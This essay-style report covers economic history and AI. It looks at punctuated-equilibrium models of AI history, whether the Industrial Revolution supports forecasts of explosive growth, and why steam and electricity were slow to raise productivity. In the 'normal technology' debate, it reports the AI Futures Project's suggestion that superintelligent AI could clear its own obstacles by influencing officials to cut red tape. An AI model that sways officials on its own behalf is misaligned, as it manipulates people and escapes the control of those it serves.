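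Richard Lenski's laboratory has been running a small version of the replay since 1988, with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that began almost identical. All 12 evolved to grow faster in broadly similar ways, which favors Conway Morris. But after more than 30,000 generations, only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in its broth, when oxygen was present. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in samples taken after about generation 20,000. Some earlier chance change had made it possible, which favors Gould. These results suggest that the role of chance differs from trait to trait, though they can't settle what happened in the Cambrian.

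Even if Gould was right, the conclusion about leverage doesn't follow. When small accidents decide the outcome, an early push can have a huge effect, but nobody can tell in which direction. Steering requires early choices with lasting, foreseeable effects. Mokyr's point about chance and prediction is therefore as much a reason to doubt confident steering as confident forecasting.

Early choices in technology are also easier to undo. Spark transmitters dominated the first two decades of wireless, and then continuous waves replaced them. It is also hard to know what counts as early. Someone could have called 2012, 2017 or 2022 the moment of greatest leverage over AI, with equally good reason. The case for acting early has to rest on specific decisions that would be hard to reverse, and we can't identify those decisions by studying the Cambrian.

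### AI history in geological eras

Baciak and colleagues apply punctuated equilibrium to AI. They divide its history into five eras, each with a dominant method, and name most of them after geological eras.

| Era | Years | Event that ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Abiogenesis | 1943–1956 | Dartmouth Conference, which founded AI as a field |
| Paleozoic | 1956–1986 | Collapse of rule-based expert systems |
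| Mesozoic | 1986–2012 | AlexNet |
| Cenozoic | 2012–2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models |
| Generative AI | 2017–present | |

In the theory, "equilibrium" means that little changes between bursts, and a list of dominant methods doesn't show that. The short Cenozoic, for instance, included AlphaGo. Baciak and colleagues also argue that the transitions are speeding up, writing that the interval from GPT-3 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was less than half that from AlexNet to the transformer. But the first interval was only slightly shorter, at 51 months (June 2020 to September 2024) compared with about 56 (autumn 2012 to June 2017).

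They propose a formal test for a burst, which is a sudden rise in the entropy of AI systems' shares of use (a measure of how evenly use is spread). They do not carry out the calculation, and the test would miss a takeover by a single product, because entropy would fall. If ten systems have equal shares, the entropy is 2.3. If one of them then takes 91 percent and leaves the others 1 percent each, it falls to 0.5.

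The paper's main predictions are about model size. Baciak and colleagues score an AI system on capability, trust, cost and compliance with national requirements, and weight these criteria according to who is using it. They estimate that the best size is about 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for a Silicon Valley startup and 45 billion for a regulated European institution. They predict that small specialized models working together can beat the largest general ones in many institutions, and that better coordination rather than a bigger model will cause the next great transition.

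Much of this follows from the formula's assumption that trust falls as models grow. If institutions came to trust larger models more because those models made fewer mistakes, much of the penalty for size would disappear. Baciak and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Code, the paper's leading example of coordination, runs on one of the largest models, so it supports the prediction about coordination but not the one about small models.

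The biology contributes very little. Baciak and colleagues compare countries with different rules to isolated populations that grow into separate species. Yet they note that most national models share the same basic design and similar training methods, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to use. Populations that exchange this much would not normally become separate species. Baciak and colleagues also write that their mathematics "operates independently of the metaphor". The predictions therefore don't depend on the metaphor being right, but they also get no support from it.

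### ChatGPT as a test case

Distinguishing a burst in use from a burst in the technology requires a measure of capability before and after the event. For AlphaFold, a regular blind test of protein structure prediction provides that measure. The median score on the hardest proteins rose from about 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020, when AlphaFold's second version entered. Biologists could not run that version themselves until the summer of 2021, so the jump in capability came before the rise in use.

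The order was different with ChatGPT. It reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, but OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early that year, and developers were already paying to use closely related models. The main technical advance, training on human feedback, was public by January 2022, when OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The November release let anyone use such a model for free by typing into a chat window. Baciak and colleagues rightly call this a "deployment innovation", though they also treat it as one of the great discontinuities in AI's evolution.

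ChatGPT is thus closer to broadcasting than to the triode. A technology that had been improving for years moved from developers to the general public, who wanted something different from it. Outsiders can see this because the earlier models were on sale. If a company trains a much better model in secret and releases it to everyone at once, the two kinds of burst will look identical until somebody tests the new model against the old ones.

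A burst in use may also cause a later burst in the technology itself, since Levinthal expects development to speed up when a new use brings in more resources. Baciak and colleagues cite an index combining many AI tests, on which the leading models gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. They present this as evidence of punctuated equilibrium, but a gain of 8 points a year is not stasis. The speed-up came about 17 months after ChatGPT's release, and they attribute it partly to greater investment in training. This fits Levinthal's account, although the timing alone can't show that ChatGPT's success caused the speed-up.

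## Does the Industrial Revolution make explosive growth credible?

Explosive growth means economic growth at about ten times the modern rate, often put at 20 to 30 percent a year. Even China never sustained more than about 10 percent while catching up with richer countries. People who expect explosive growth from AI often reply that growth sped up more than tenfold in the Industrial Revolution and could do so again. An English farmer in 1700 would have been wrong to dismiss the growth of the next two centuries, even though he would have found it hard to believe.

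### How much growth sped up

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) gives the figures behind this argument before criticizing it. British income per person grew by around 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then accelerated, reaching about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times the earlier rate. Income doubles in about 990 years at the earlier rate, 68 years at the later one, and less than 4 years at 20 percent a year.

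Other economists' figures give very different ratios, about 4 in one case and 200 in another. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth in British income per person at 0.13 percent a year before 1700 and 0.48 percent between 1700 and 1870, which he calls "not particularly fast". Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, an essay from November 2026, has growth rising from 0.01 percent to the 2 percent seen in rich economies today.

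| Figures from | Slow period | Fast period | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadberry | 0.13% (1086–1700) | 0.48% (1700–1870) | 4 times |
| Clancy | 0.07% (1252–1652) | 1.02% (1850–1913) | 15 times |
| Halperin | 0.01% (before about 1750) | 2% (today) | 200 times |

The ratio varies so much partly because the early growth rate is close to zero, so a tiny change in that estimate changes the ratio a lot. On Clancy's figures, growth rose by 0.95 percentage points, whereas going from 2 percent to 20 percent would be a rise of 18 points. Explosive growth would therefore be a smaller change than the Industrial Revolution if we compare ratios, but 19 times as large if we compare percentage points. We can't determine from the British figures which comparison to use.

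Broadberry also thinks that Britain pulled ahead of other countries mainly because its economy seldom shrank. An economy that grows 3 percent in half of all years and shrinks 2.8 percent in the other half barely grows at all. If the bad years stop, average growth rises many times over, even though the good years are no better. Rich economies now shrink so rarely that avoiding every recession would add little to their average growth.

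Even at its peak, British growth was modest by today's standards. In *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, Rinehart (2026) puts it at 2.3 percent a year in the strongest period, the mid-nineteenth century. The United States averaged 2.2 percent from 2000 to 2025. These rates are for total output. Britain's population was growing by more than 1 percent a year, so its income per person grew only about half as fast. The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a large change in the growth rate, but not for growth of anything like 20 percent a year.

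### Hunting, farming, industry

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years. He describes three modes of growth, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady rate. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

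In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online post, Hanson (1998) took the world economy of the 1990s to be doubling every 15 years. A mode a hundred times faster would double it every 55 days. If the industrial mode, like earlier ones, gives way after multiplying output by a few hundred, it should last eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years. Hanson thought it was already about a century old, and therefore suggested that a faster mode might begin within 50 years. He put the new mode's doubling time between one month and four years.

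The longest doubling time in that range is 48 times the shortest, a reasonable spread for a forecast based on only two transitions. In Hanson's model, the transition to industry was also smoother than the transition to farming, because industry worked alongside farming, whereas farming replaced hunting. He wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new growth mode. The pattern doesn't identify what would cause one, so it gives no reason to think that AI in particular would.

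### A model that reaches infinity

David Roodman replaced the separate modes with a single continuous process in which the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy. A larger economy has more people and resources to produce new ideas, and those ideas make it grow faster.

To see where this leads, let *Y* be world output and suppose that its growth rate is *aY*, where *a* is a constant. Output then increases at the rate d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*². Now consider 1/*Y*, which shrinks as output grows. Its rate of change is −(d*Y*/d*t*)/*Y*², which equals −*a*, so it falls by the same amount every year:

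1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₀ − *at*

Because 1/*Y* falls by a fixed amount each year, it reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*aY*₀), when *Y* becomes infinite. Since *aY*₀ is the initial growth rate, an economy that starts out growing at 3 percent a year would have infinite output after 1/0.03, or about 33, years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (about 17 years, then 8, then 4), as in the sequence that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed. With exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so output never becomes infinite.

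Roodman described his results in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. His data run from $1.6 billion of output in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people produced $400 each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The relationship he found is less steep than in the example. His projections imply that when output is ten times as large, it grows about 3.6 times as fast. But output still becomes infinite on a finite date, as it does whenever its growth rate is proportional to some positive power of its size. Roodman hoped that adding random shocks, to represent events like the Black Death, would make infinity avoidable, but it didn't. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

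Nobody thinks output can be infinite, including Roodman, who concluded that a system like this is unstable and might as easily collapse as explode. An earlier forecast of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

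Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high. Every figure since 1990 was unusually low. On the curve that leads to 2047, the world economy would have been growing by 6 or 7 percent a year in 2019 and by about 9 percent in 2026, but it is actually growing by around 3 percent. The model thus underestimates growth during industrialization and overestimates it now, the two periods that matter most for the argument about AI.

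### How good are the ancient figures?

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that most of the early data are too unreliable to show any pattern. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer had used estimates of world population to argue for accelerating growth. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

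Errors in such figures can create or remove an apparent acceleration. The widely used estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these estimates, growth averages 0.04 percent a year before 1 CE and 0.06 percent from then to 1500, so it appears to speed up. If the population in 1 CE was 255 million, one and a half times the estimate, growth slows from 0.04 to 0.03 percent instead.

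Garfinkel accepts that growth increased around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that the increase continued an older trend. The data fit a one-off phase change at least as well as they fit a continuing trend. On the phase-change view, something removed a barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop, and the economy moved fairly quickly from one stable growth rate to another.

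Paul Christiano replied in the comments that removing bad data should leave us uncertain rather than favor the phase change. A series of separate growth rates needs more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also pointed out that growth kept rising between 1500 and the twentieth century, when the data are better, and that this fits a gradual acceleration. But a single phase change could also take several centuries, so the better data don't settle the question.

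Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE and found that the larger a region's initial population, the more advanced its technology was by 1500. If the order were random, the two rankings would match perfectly one time in 120. The result supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, though with only five regions, differences in land and climate could also explain it.

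It is also unclear how far the Industrial Revolution departed from the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that it lies almost exactly on the trend in one very crude analysis, whereas Roodman's simulations suggest a break. If economists can't agree on whether the acceleration around 1800 broke from the trend, it is hard to say whether to expect another one.

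### Clancy's yardstick

Clancy accepts the British figures but doesn't think they make a tenfold acceleration believable today. He argues that single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common at the start of the Industrial Revolution but are rare now.

Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose that yearly growth in preindustrial Britain averaged 0.07 percent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5 percentage points, because harvests varied so much. Growth would then exceed ten times the average, or 0.7 percent, in about 45 years out of every 100. A country today with average growth of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 4 points would reach ten times its average, or 20 percent, about once in 300,000 years. Real economies have more extreme years than a bell curve predicts. Guyana's output rose by more than 60 percent in 2022,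 but that was because a small country had begun to pump a lot of oil.

Clancy therefore measures the Industrial Revolution against how much growth varied from year to year at the time. In the illustration, the rise of 0.95 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A fifth of today's standard deviation is 0.8 points, which would raise growth from 2 percent to 2.8 percent. Clancy's calculation from actual data also gives around 2.8 percent, which would be a real improvement but far from explosive growth.

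This measure relies on yearly fluctuations to indicate how far long-run growth can move, and there is reason to doubt that they do. When a normal harvest follows a terrible one, output jumps without any lasting progress. Preindustrial Britain would have had many years of 0.7 percent growth but never a century of it, which would have doubled income. The sustained rise was new, and comparing its size with typical harvest swings reveals little about its cause.

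By this measure, if governments became better at preventing recessions, yearly variation would fall, and so would the acceleration that counts as equivalent to the Industrial Revolution, even though steadier business cycles wouldn't make AI any less productive. Clancy's calculation works much better as a reply to people who treat the 15-fold increase as evidence in itself than as a forecast of what AI will do. It shows that a tenfold increase was much less dramatic when growth was close to zero.

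### Workers that can be copied

The case for explosive growth can rest on a mechanism instead of precedent, and Tom Davidson described one in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Ideas still raised output, but output no longer increased the population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. If AI could do people's work, extra output could pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas, and the feedback loop would resume.

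The loop accelerates because many people can use the same idea at once. A country that doubled its factories and workers could make twice as much with its existing designs. If it also improved those designs, its output would more than double.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, express this as *Y* = *AK*^β, where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is all capital, including AI workers, and β measures how much output rises when capital does. They use an estimate of how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises *A* by only 25 percent (2^0.32). If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output, so doubling both capital and research effort multiplies output by 2.5. Output then follows d*Y*/d*t* ∝ *Y*^c with *c* greater than 1. This is the same type of equation as Roodman's, but it comes from assumptions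 about AI and doesn't require any figures from the ancient world.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results are too sensitive to the exact returns assumed. If returns are slightly below a critical value, growth eventually slows, and if they are slightly above it, output accelerates towards infinity. The sensitivity is real, but Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion holds for any β above 0.68. Davidson adds that constant exponential growth is harder to explain, because most models produce it only when some quantity has exactly the right value. A more serious problem is that nobody has measured β in an economy with AI workers. Land, energy and minerals could keep it low, because investment can't increase their supply as easily as that of machines.

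Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive without new ideas if AI systems that can each do one person's work are cheap enough. They put the cost of such a system at about $15,000, at 2023 prices and assuming that it needs 10^15 calculations a second (a common estimate for the human brain). Growth would then exceed 30 percent a year if society saved and invested at least 20 percent of its income, which many countries do. But some estimates for the brain are ten times higher, and at $150,000 per system, society would have to invest its entire income to grow that fast. They expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, which would lower the cost, and AI might also need less computation than a brain.

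Saving also matters in the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of automation, which produces annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

### Work that AI can't do

All these models predict less dramatic growth if AI does most work but not all of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began at least 200 years ago and runs from the spinning jenny to computer chips. Growth in rich countries did not explode during that time. One explanation is that as machines make some things cheap, the economy comes to depend more on what is still slow or expensive to produce.

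Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much this would limit the gains. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of tasks almost free, and people move to the remaining 10 percent. If tasks substitute for one another about as poorly as labor and machines do in the American economy, output rises a hundredfold. That would mean growth of about 30 percent a year if the rise took 17 years, and less than 10 percent a year if it took 50. But the calculation assumes a practically unlimited supply of AI labor, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million human-level workers. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

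Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard theory allows explosive growth but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Five things would all have to happen:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
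- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of happening, and they were independent, the chance of all five happening would be only 17 percent. They are probably not independent, since fast automation of research would make fast automation elsewhere more likely, so the chance of all five would be higher if each still had a 70 percent chance.

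The condition about spending is the least obvious. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Once it makes up 10 percent of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to the annual growth of the whole economy, and it soon adds more as its share rises. But its share may not keep rising. If the price of what AI produces falls as fast as the quantity grows, people spend no more on it than before. If they spend less, so that its share drops from 10 percent to 1, the same rapid growth adds only half a point. Spending on computing has followed this pattern to some extent as prices fell. Whether spending on AI does the same depends on how much AI can supply of what people want, including care, housing and other people's company.

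Moll and Imas suggest that annual growth of 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable. Even that would double income in about 15 years. They have also bet that growth in American income per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent.

### How much the precedent adds

The Industrial Revolution refutes one argument against explosive growth, that growth far outside past experience can't happen. Anyone who had relied on that rule in 1700 would have been wrong. This is true whether the Industrial Revolution was a one-off phase change or part of a long acceleration, so Garfinkel's doubts about the data don't affect it. As Davidson points out, someone who thinks growth jumped once still has to explain why it couldn't jump again.

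The precedent is much less helpful about timing. On Clancy's dates, the growth rate took about 200 years to rise 15-fold, doubling roughly every 50 years. At that pace it would take about 170 years to go from 2 percent to 20 percent. Davidson gets a much shorter wait by extrapolating from a longer period. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, so the next tenfold rise might take a few decades. But this depends on the early figures that Garfinkel distrusts, and growth has since stopped accelerating.

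Halperin notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the web. He presents the choice between this more recent record and the longer acceleration as a choice of prior. The recent record deserves more weight for the next few years because it is better measured and closer to present conditions. It deserves less weight over longer periods because none of those technologies could replace workers in general. If AI can, the recent record is not much of a guide to future growth.

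The Industrial Revolution may be most useful as an example of how substituting for a scarce input can lift a limit on growth. *Explosive growth from substitution* interprets it as a shift away from land. Preindustrial economies got their food, fuel and clothing from land, and the supply of land was nearly fixed. Coal and machines made output depend less on land, so growth could continue for longer. Labor now limits growth in a similar way, because investment can produce more machines but not more workers, and AI might remove that limit too.

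Unlike the 15-fold increase, the comparison between land and labor offers a possible shared cause, which we can check against data. If AI were freeing production from labor, workers' share of national income should fall, as land's share did. *Explosive growth from substitution* reports that labor's share has not declined much so far in the 2020s.

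## Why did steam and electricity take decades to pay off, and will AI?

Even if AI could take over much of people's work, output would rise only as firms put it to use. People who expect this to take decades usually point to steam and electricity. Steam was slow to pay off mainly because early engines cost so much to run. Electricity was slow to pay off because owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit much from it, and this delay is more relevant to AI.

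Economists class steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, and Jovanovic and Rousseau later used their criteria to compare electricity with information technology. Such a technology has many uses, steadily improves, and makes research more productive in the industries that use it. The small electric motor, for instance, made it worth inventing the vacuum cleaner. The gains can therefore be very large, but they come late because people have to make those further inventions first. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) says that AI probably qualifies, and adds that it is also a new way of coming up with ideas.

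### Steam stayed expensive

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To find out when steam began to matter, Nicholas Crafts estimated how much it added each year to the growth of output per worker in Britain in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). From 1850 to 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year, and income from steam engines made up 1.2 percent of national income. Multiplying these gives 0.06 percentage points of growth from the increased number of engines. Savings from the falling cost of each horsepower added another 0.06 points. Railways, which Crafts treated in a similar way, added 0.26.

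| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in British output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

In the thirty years to 1830, steam made British workers about 0.6 percent more productive in total. In the twenty years after 1850 it made them about 8 percent more productive, mostly through railways.

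Cost explains much of steam's delay. A Lancashire textile mill paid about £20 a year for each steam horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. Many mills stayed with water power, and steam did not match the total horsepower of British waterwheels until 1830. High-pressure engines burned much less coal than Watt's low-pressure ones, but they needed better boilers, which reached textile mills only in the 1840s. By 1870 the yearly cost per horsepower had fallen to £8. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

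Crafts left out steam's indirect benefits, such as letting factories cluster in cities. He thinks most of these came after 1850, so counting them would make steam's main effect look later.

Kishtainy, who draws on Crafts, also blames the delay on reorganization, since steam meant moving workers into factories. Crafts puts more weight on the engine itself. If he is right, steam is a poor guide to AI's timetable. The cost of a horsepower took seventy years to fall by 60 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and at that rate the same fall takes between three and four years.

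### Electricity and the redesigned factory

By the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers had spread widely. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. He published the best-known version of this comparison in 1990.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the History News Network's retelling of David's argument. Most factories still ran on steam or water. A single large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to every machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep machines close to the engine, and placed each machine where the shafts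 could reach it instead of where it best suited the work.

At first, factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. It is a good example of Romer's rule, which predicts that a new tool will carry on an old routine.

In the 1900s and 1910s many factories moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. This let a foreman stop one group while the others kept working. But owners often left the old engines and belts in place, so they had paid for two power systems and were using one, which lowered measured productivity because they had more equipment for the same output.

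The big gains came with "unit drive", which put a motor on each machine. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have a lighter roof and a single floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and mechanics could repair one machine without stopping the rest, but all this required a new building.

Electricity drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery in 1900, according to *The Productivity Paradox*, a summary of David's account. The share did not reach half until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing then rose by about 5 percentage points, and David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for roughly half of that rise.

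David blamed the delay largely on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", as quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Suppose an old steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric one costs $80,000 to run plus $30,000 a year to pay for the building and motors. The owner saves $10,000 a year by keeping the old factory. When it wears out, rebuilding it would also cost $30,000 a year, bringing the total for steam to $130,000, compared with $110,000 for electricity, so the owner switches. The first modern electric factories appeared in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, where firms were building anyway.

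Electricity was not the only cause of the boom in the 1920s. David and Gavin Wright later pointed out that labor had become much more expensive after the First World War, when immigration to the United States fell, which gave owners another reason to rebuild. Skeptics have argued that the spread of electricity has little in common with the spread of computers, a view David rejected in later work.

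### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that general-purpose technologies need large "intangible and often unmeasured investments" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2019). Firms have to write new procedures, retrain staff and reorganize records. Statisticians count the wages for this work as a cost, but mostly don't count what it produces.

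A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For three years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the business around a new technology, so output falls to 90 units a year. Then all 100 return to production and each makes 1.12 units a year, for a total of 112. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 24 percent, though the real improvement is 12 percent. The firm loses 30 units during the redesign and gains 12 a year afterward, so it breaks even halfway through the sixth year. On a graph, the dip and climb look like the letter J.

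Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017.

But the J-curve does not mean that disappointing productivity among firms that use AI is a sign of coming gains. A firm that spends three years on a worthless redesign also drops to 90 units, and nobody can tell it from the successful firm until the fourth year. Finding that firms are actually redesigning their work would be better evidence.

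### "Normal" or "profoundly abnormal"

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), apply this history to AI most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think people can treat it as a tool and remain in control of it, and because they expect its transformative effects to take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

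Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and in risky uses that limit is often safety. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a hospital program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

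Narayanan restated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in July. He said that adaptation is the slowest stage and has not really begun even in software engineering, which took up AI early. He also said that simply swapping steam for electric power in factories "did not work". On David's account, the swap did work but saved little. The difference matters because a modest saving can make an old arrangement last longer. A firm that gets some benefit from giving every employee a chatbot may see less need to reorganize.

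The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a point-by-point reply. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. It makes four main arguments about speed:

- The boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may deliberate for years over a sepsis program, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.
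- AI is general and somewhat like a person, so it fits into existing work as an assistant would. A lawyer who can brief a paralegal can brief a chatbot.
- The users who matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone.
- Superintelligent AI could remove the remaining obstacles itself, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

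The group concedes that factories are harder, because they need robots and new equipment, but doesn't think this will hold AI back for long.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answered that "using AI" covers very different things. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 76 percent, but the two surveys probably asked different questions. Even if many doctors check treatment plans with ChatGPT, that does not mean hospitals have reorganized their work around AI.

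### Can AI do the reorganizing?

Much of this exchange concerns how to read the same statistics, but the two sides disagree more fundamentally about whether better AI can remove the obstacles to using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these obstacles "won't be overcome through capability improvement", while the AI Futures Project expects sufficiently capable AI to overcome them. *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to where each side thinks progress happens. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges largely inside a laboratory, but Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on constant feedback from real-world use.

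Electrification was slow partly because companies had to reorganize their factories, and electric motors could not help with the redesign. AI can already help with redesign by drafting a new procedure, writing the code that connects two databases and teaching an employee to use the result, though design is only part of reorganizing.

Suppose a hospital wants AI to make the first diagnosis for every patient. The staff need three years to redesign the work and connect the records, then two years to test the system on patients. Insurers, regulators and courts need another five to settle who is responsible for mistakes. If AI could redesign the work and connect the records instantly, the change would still take seven years instead of ten.

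AI could speed up the testing in those seven years only so much, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover. Narayanan notes that clinical trials of new treatments often take 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project has a stronger case when it comes to reaching agreement, which has no such natural limit, since a capable AI could draft the rules and propose compromises. But a lack of intelligence doesn't seem to be what keeps people from agreeing, because they often fail to agree even when the answer is obvious. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though everyone can see the harm in failing to modernize.

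A new company can build its work around AI from the start instead of reorganizing an old business, much as the growing industries of the 1910s built electric factories while others waited for old ones to wear out. This supports the argument about the boldest users. It should apply best in markets that anyone can enter, such as software or advertising, and will apply less well to hospitals, schools and courts. Written procedures also don't wear out as buildings do, so an established firm may never reach a point when replacing them is cheaper than keeping them.

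Both sides could therefore be right about different parts of the economy. AI companies have reorganized quickly, as Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research shows. Narayanan accepts that AI may come to improve itself in the lab, and he and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if it does. The two sides still disagree about how much faster the rest of the economy would then change. The AI Futures Project gives a plausible account of how this could happen, but it has no example yet of AI removing a legal or institutional obstacle to its own use. Some economists model explosive growth, which would require AI to overcome such obstacles across much of the economy.

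### First use and economic effect

People began using generative AI very quickly. In a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 40 percent of American adults were using it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But a computer cost thousands of dollars, while ChatGPT was free and ran on equipment people already owned.

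Most people also used AI lightly. Based on the survey, it assisted with an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, productivity across the economy would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. When the same economists repeated the survey in August 2025, about 55 percent of working-age adults were using generative AI, and it was used for 5.7 percent of working hours.

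Firms report using AI less than individuals do. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. About 4 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 9 percent in the summer of 2025. Many employees evidently use AI at firms that say they don't use it.

OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users chose one on a given day, according to figures from Narayanan that the publisher Tim O'Reilly reports. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a reasoning model automatically when a question seems to need it. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably treat the low figure as evidence of slow adoption. But the later increase is evidence that adoption can also be fast, because the product changed and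 millions of people didn't have to change their habits.

| Technology | Starting point | Spread | Largest effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Equal to water power in 1830 | 1850–1870 |
| Electricity in US factories | Generating stations, 1881 | Half of factory power in the 1920s | 1920s |
| Generative AI in the US | ChatGPT, 2022 | 40 percent of adults in 2024 | Not yet known |

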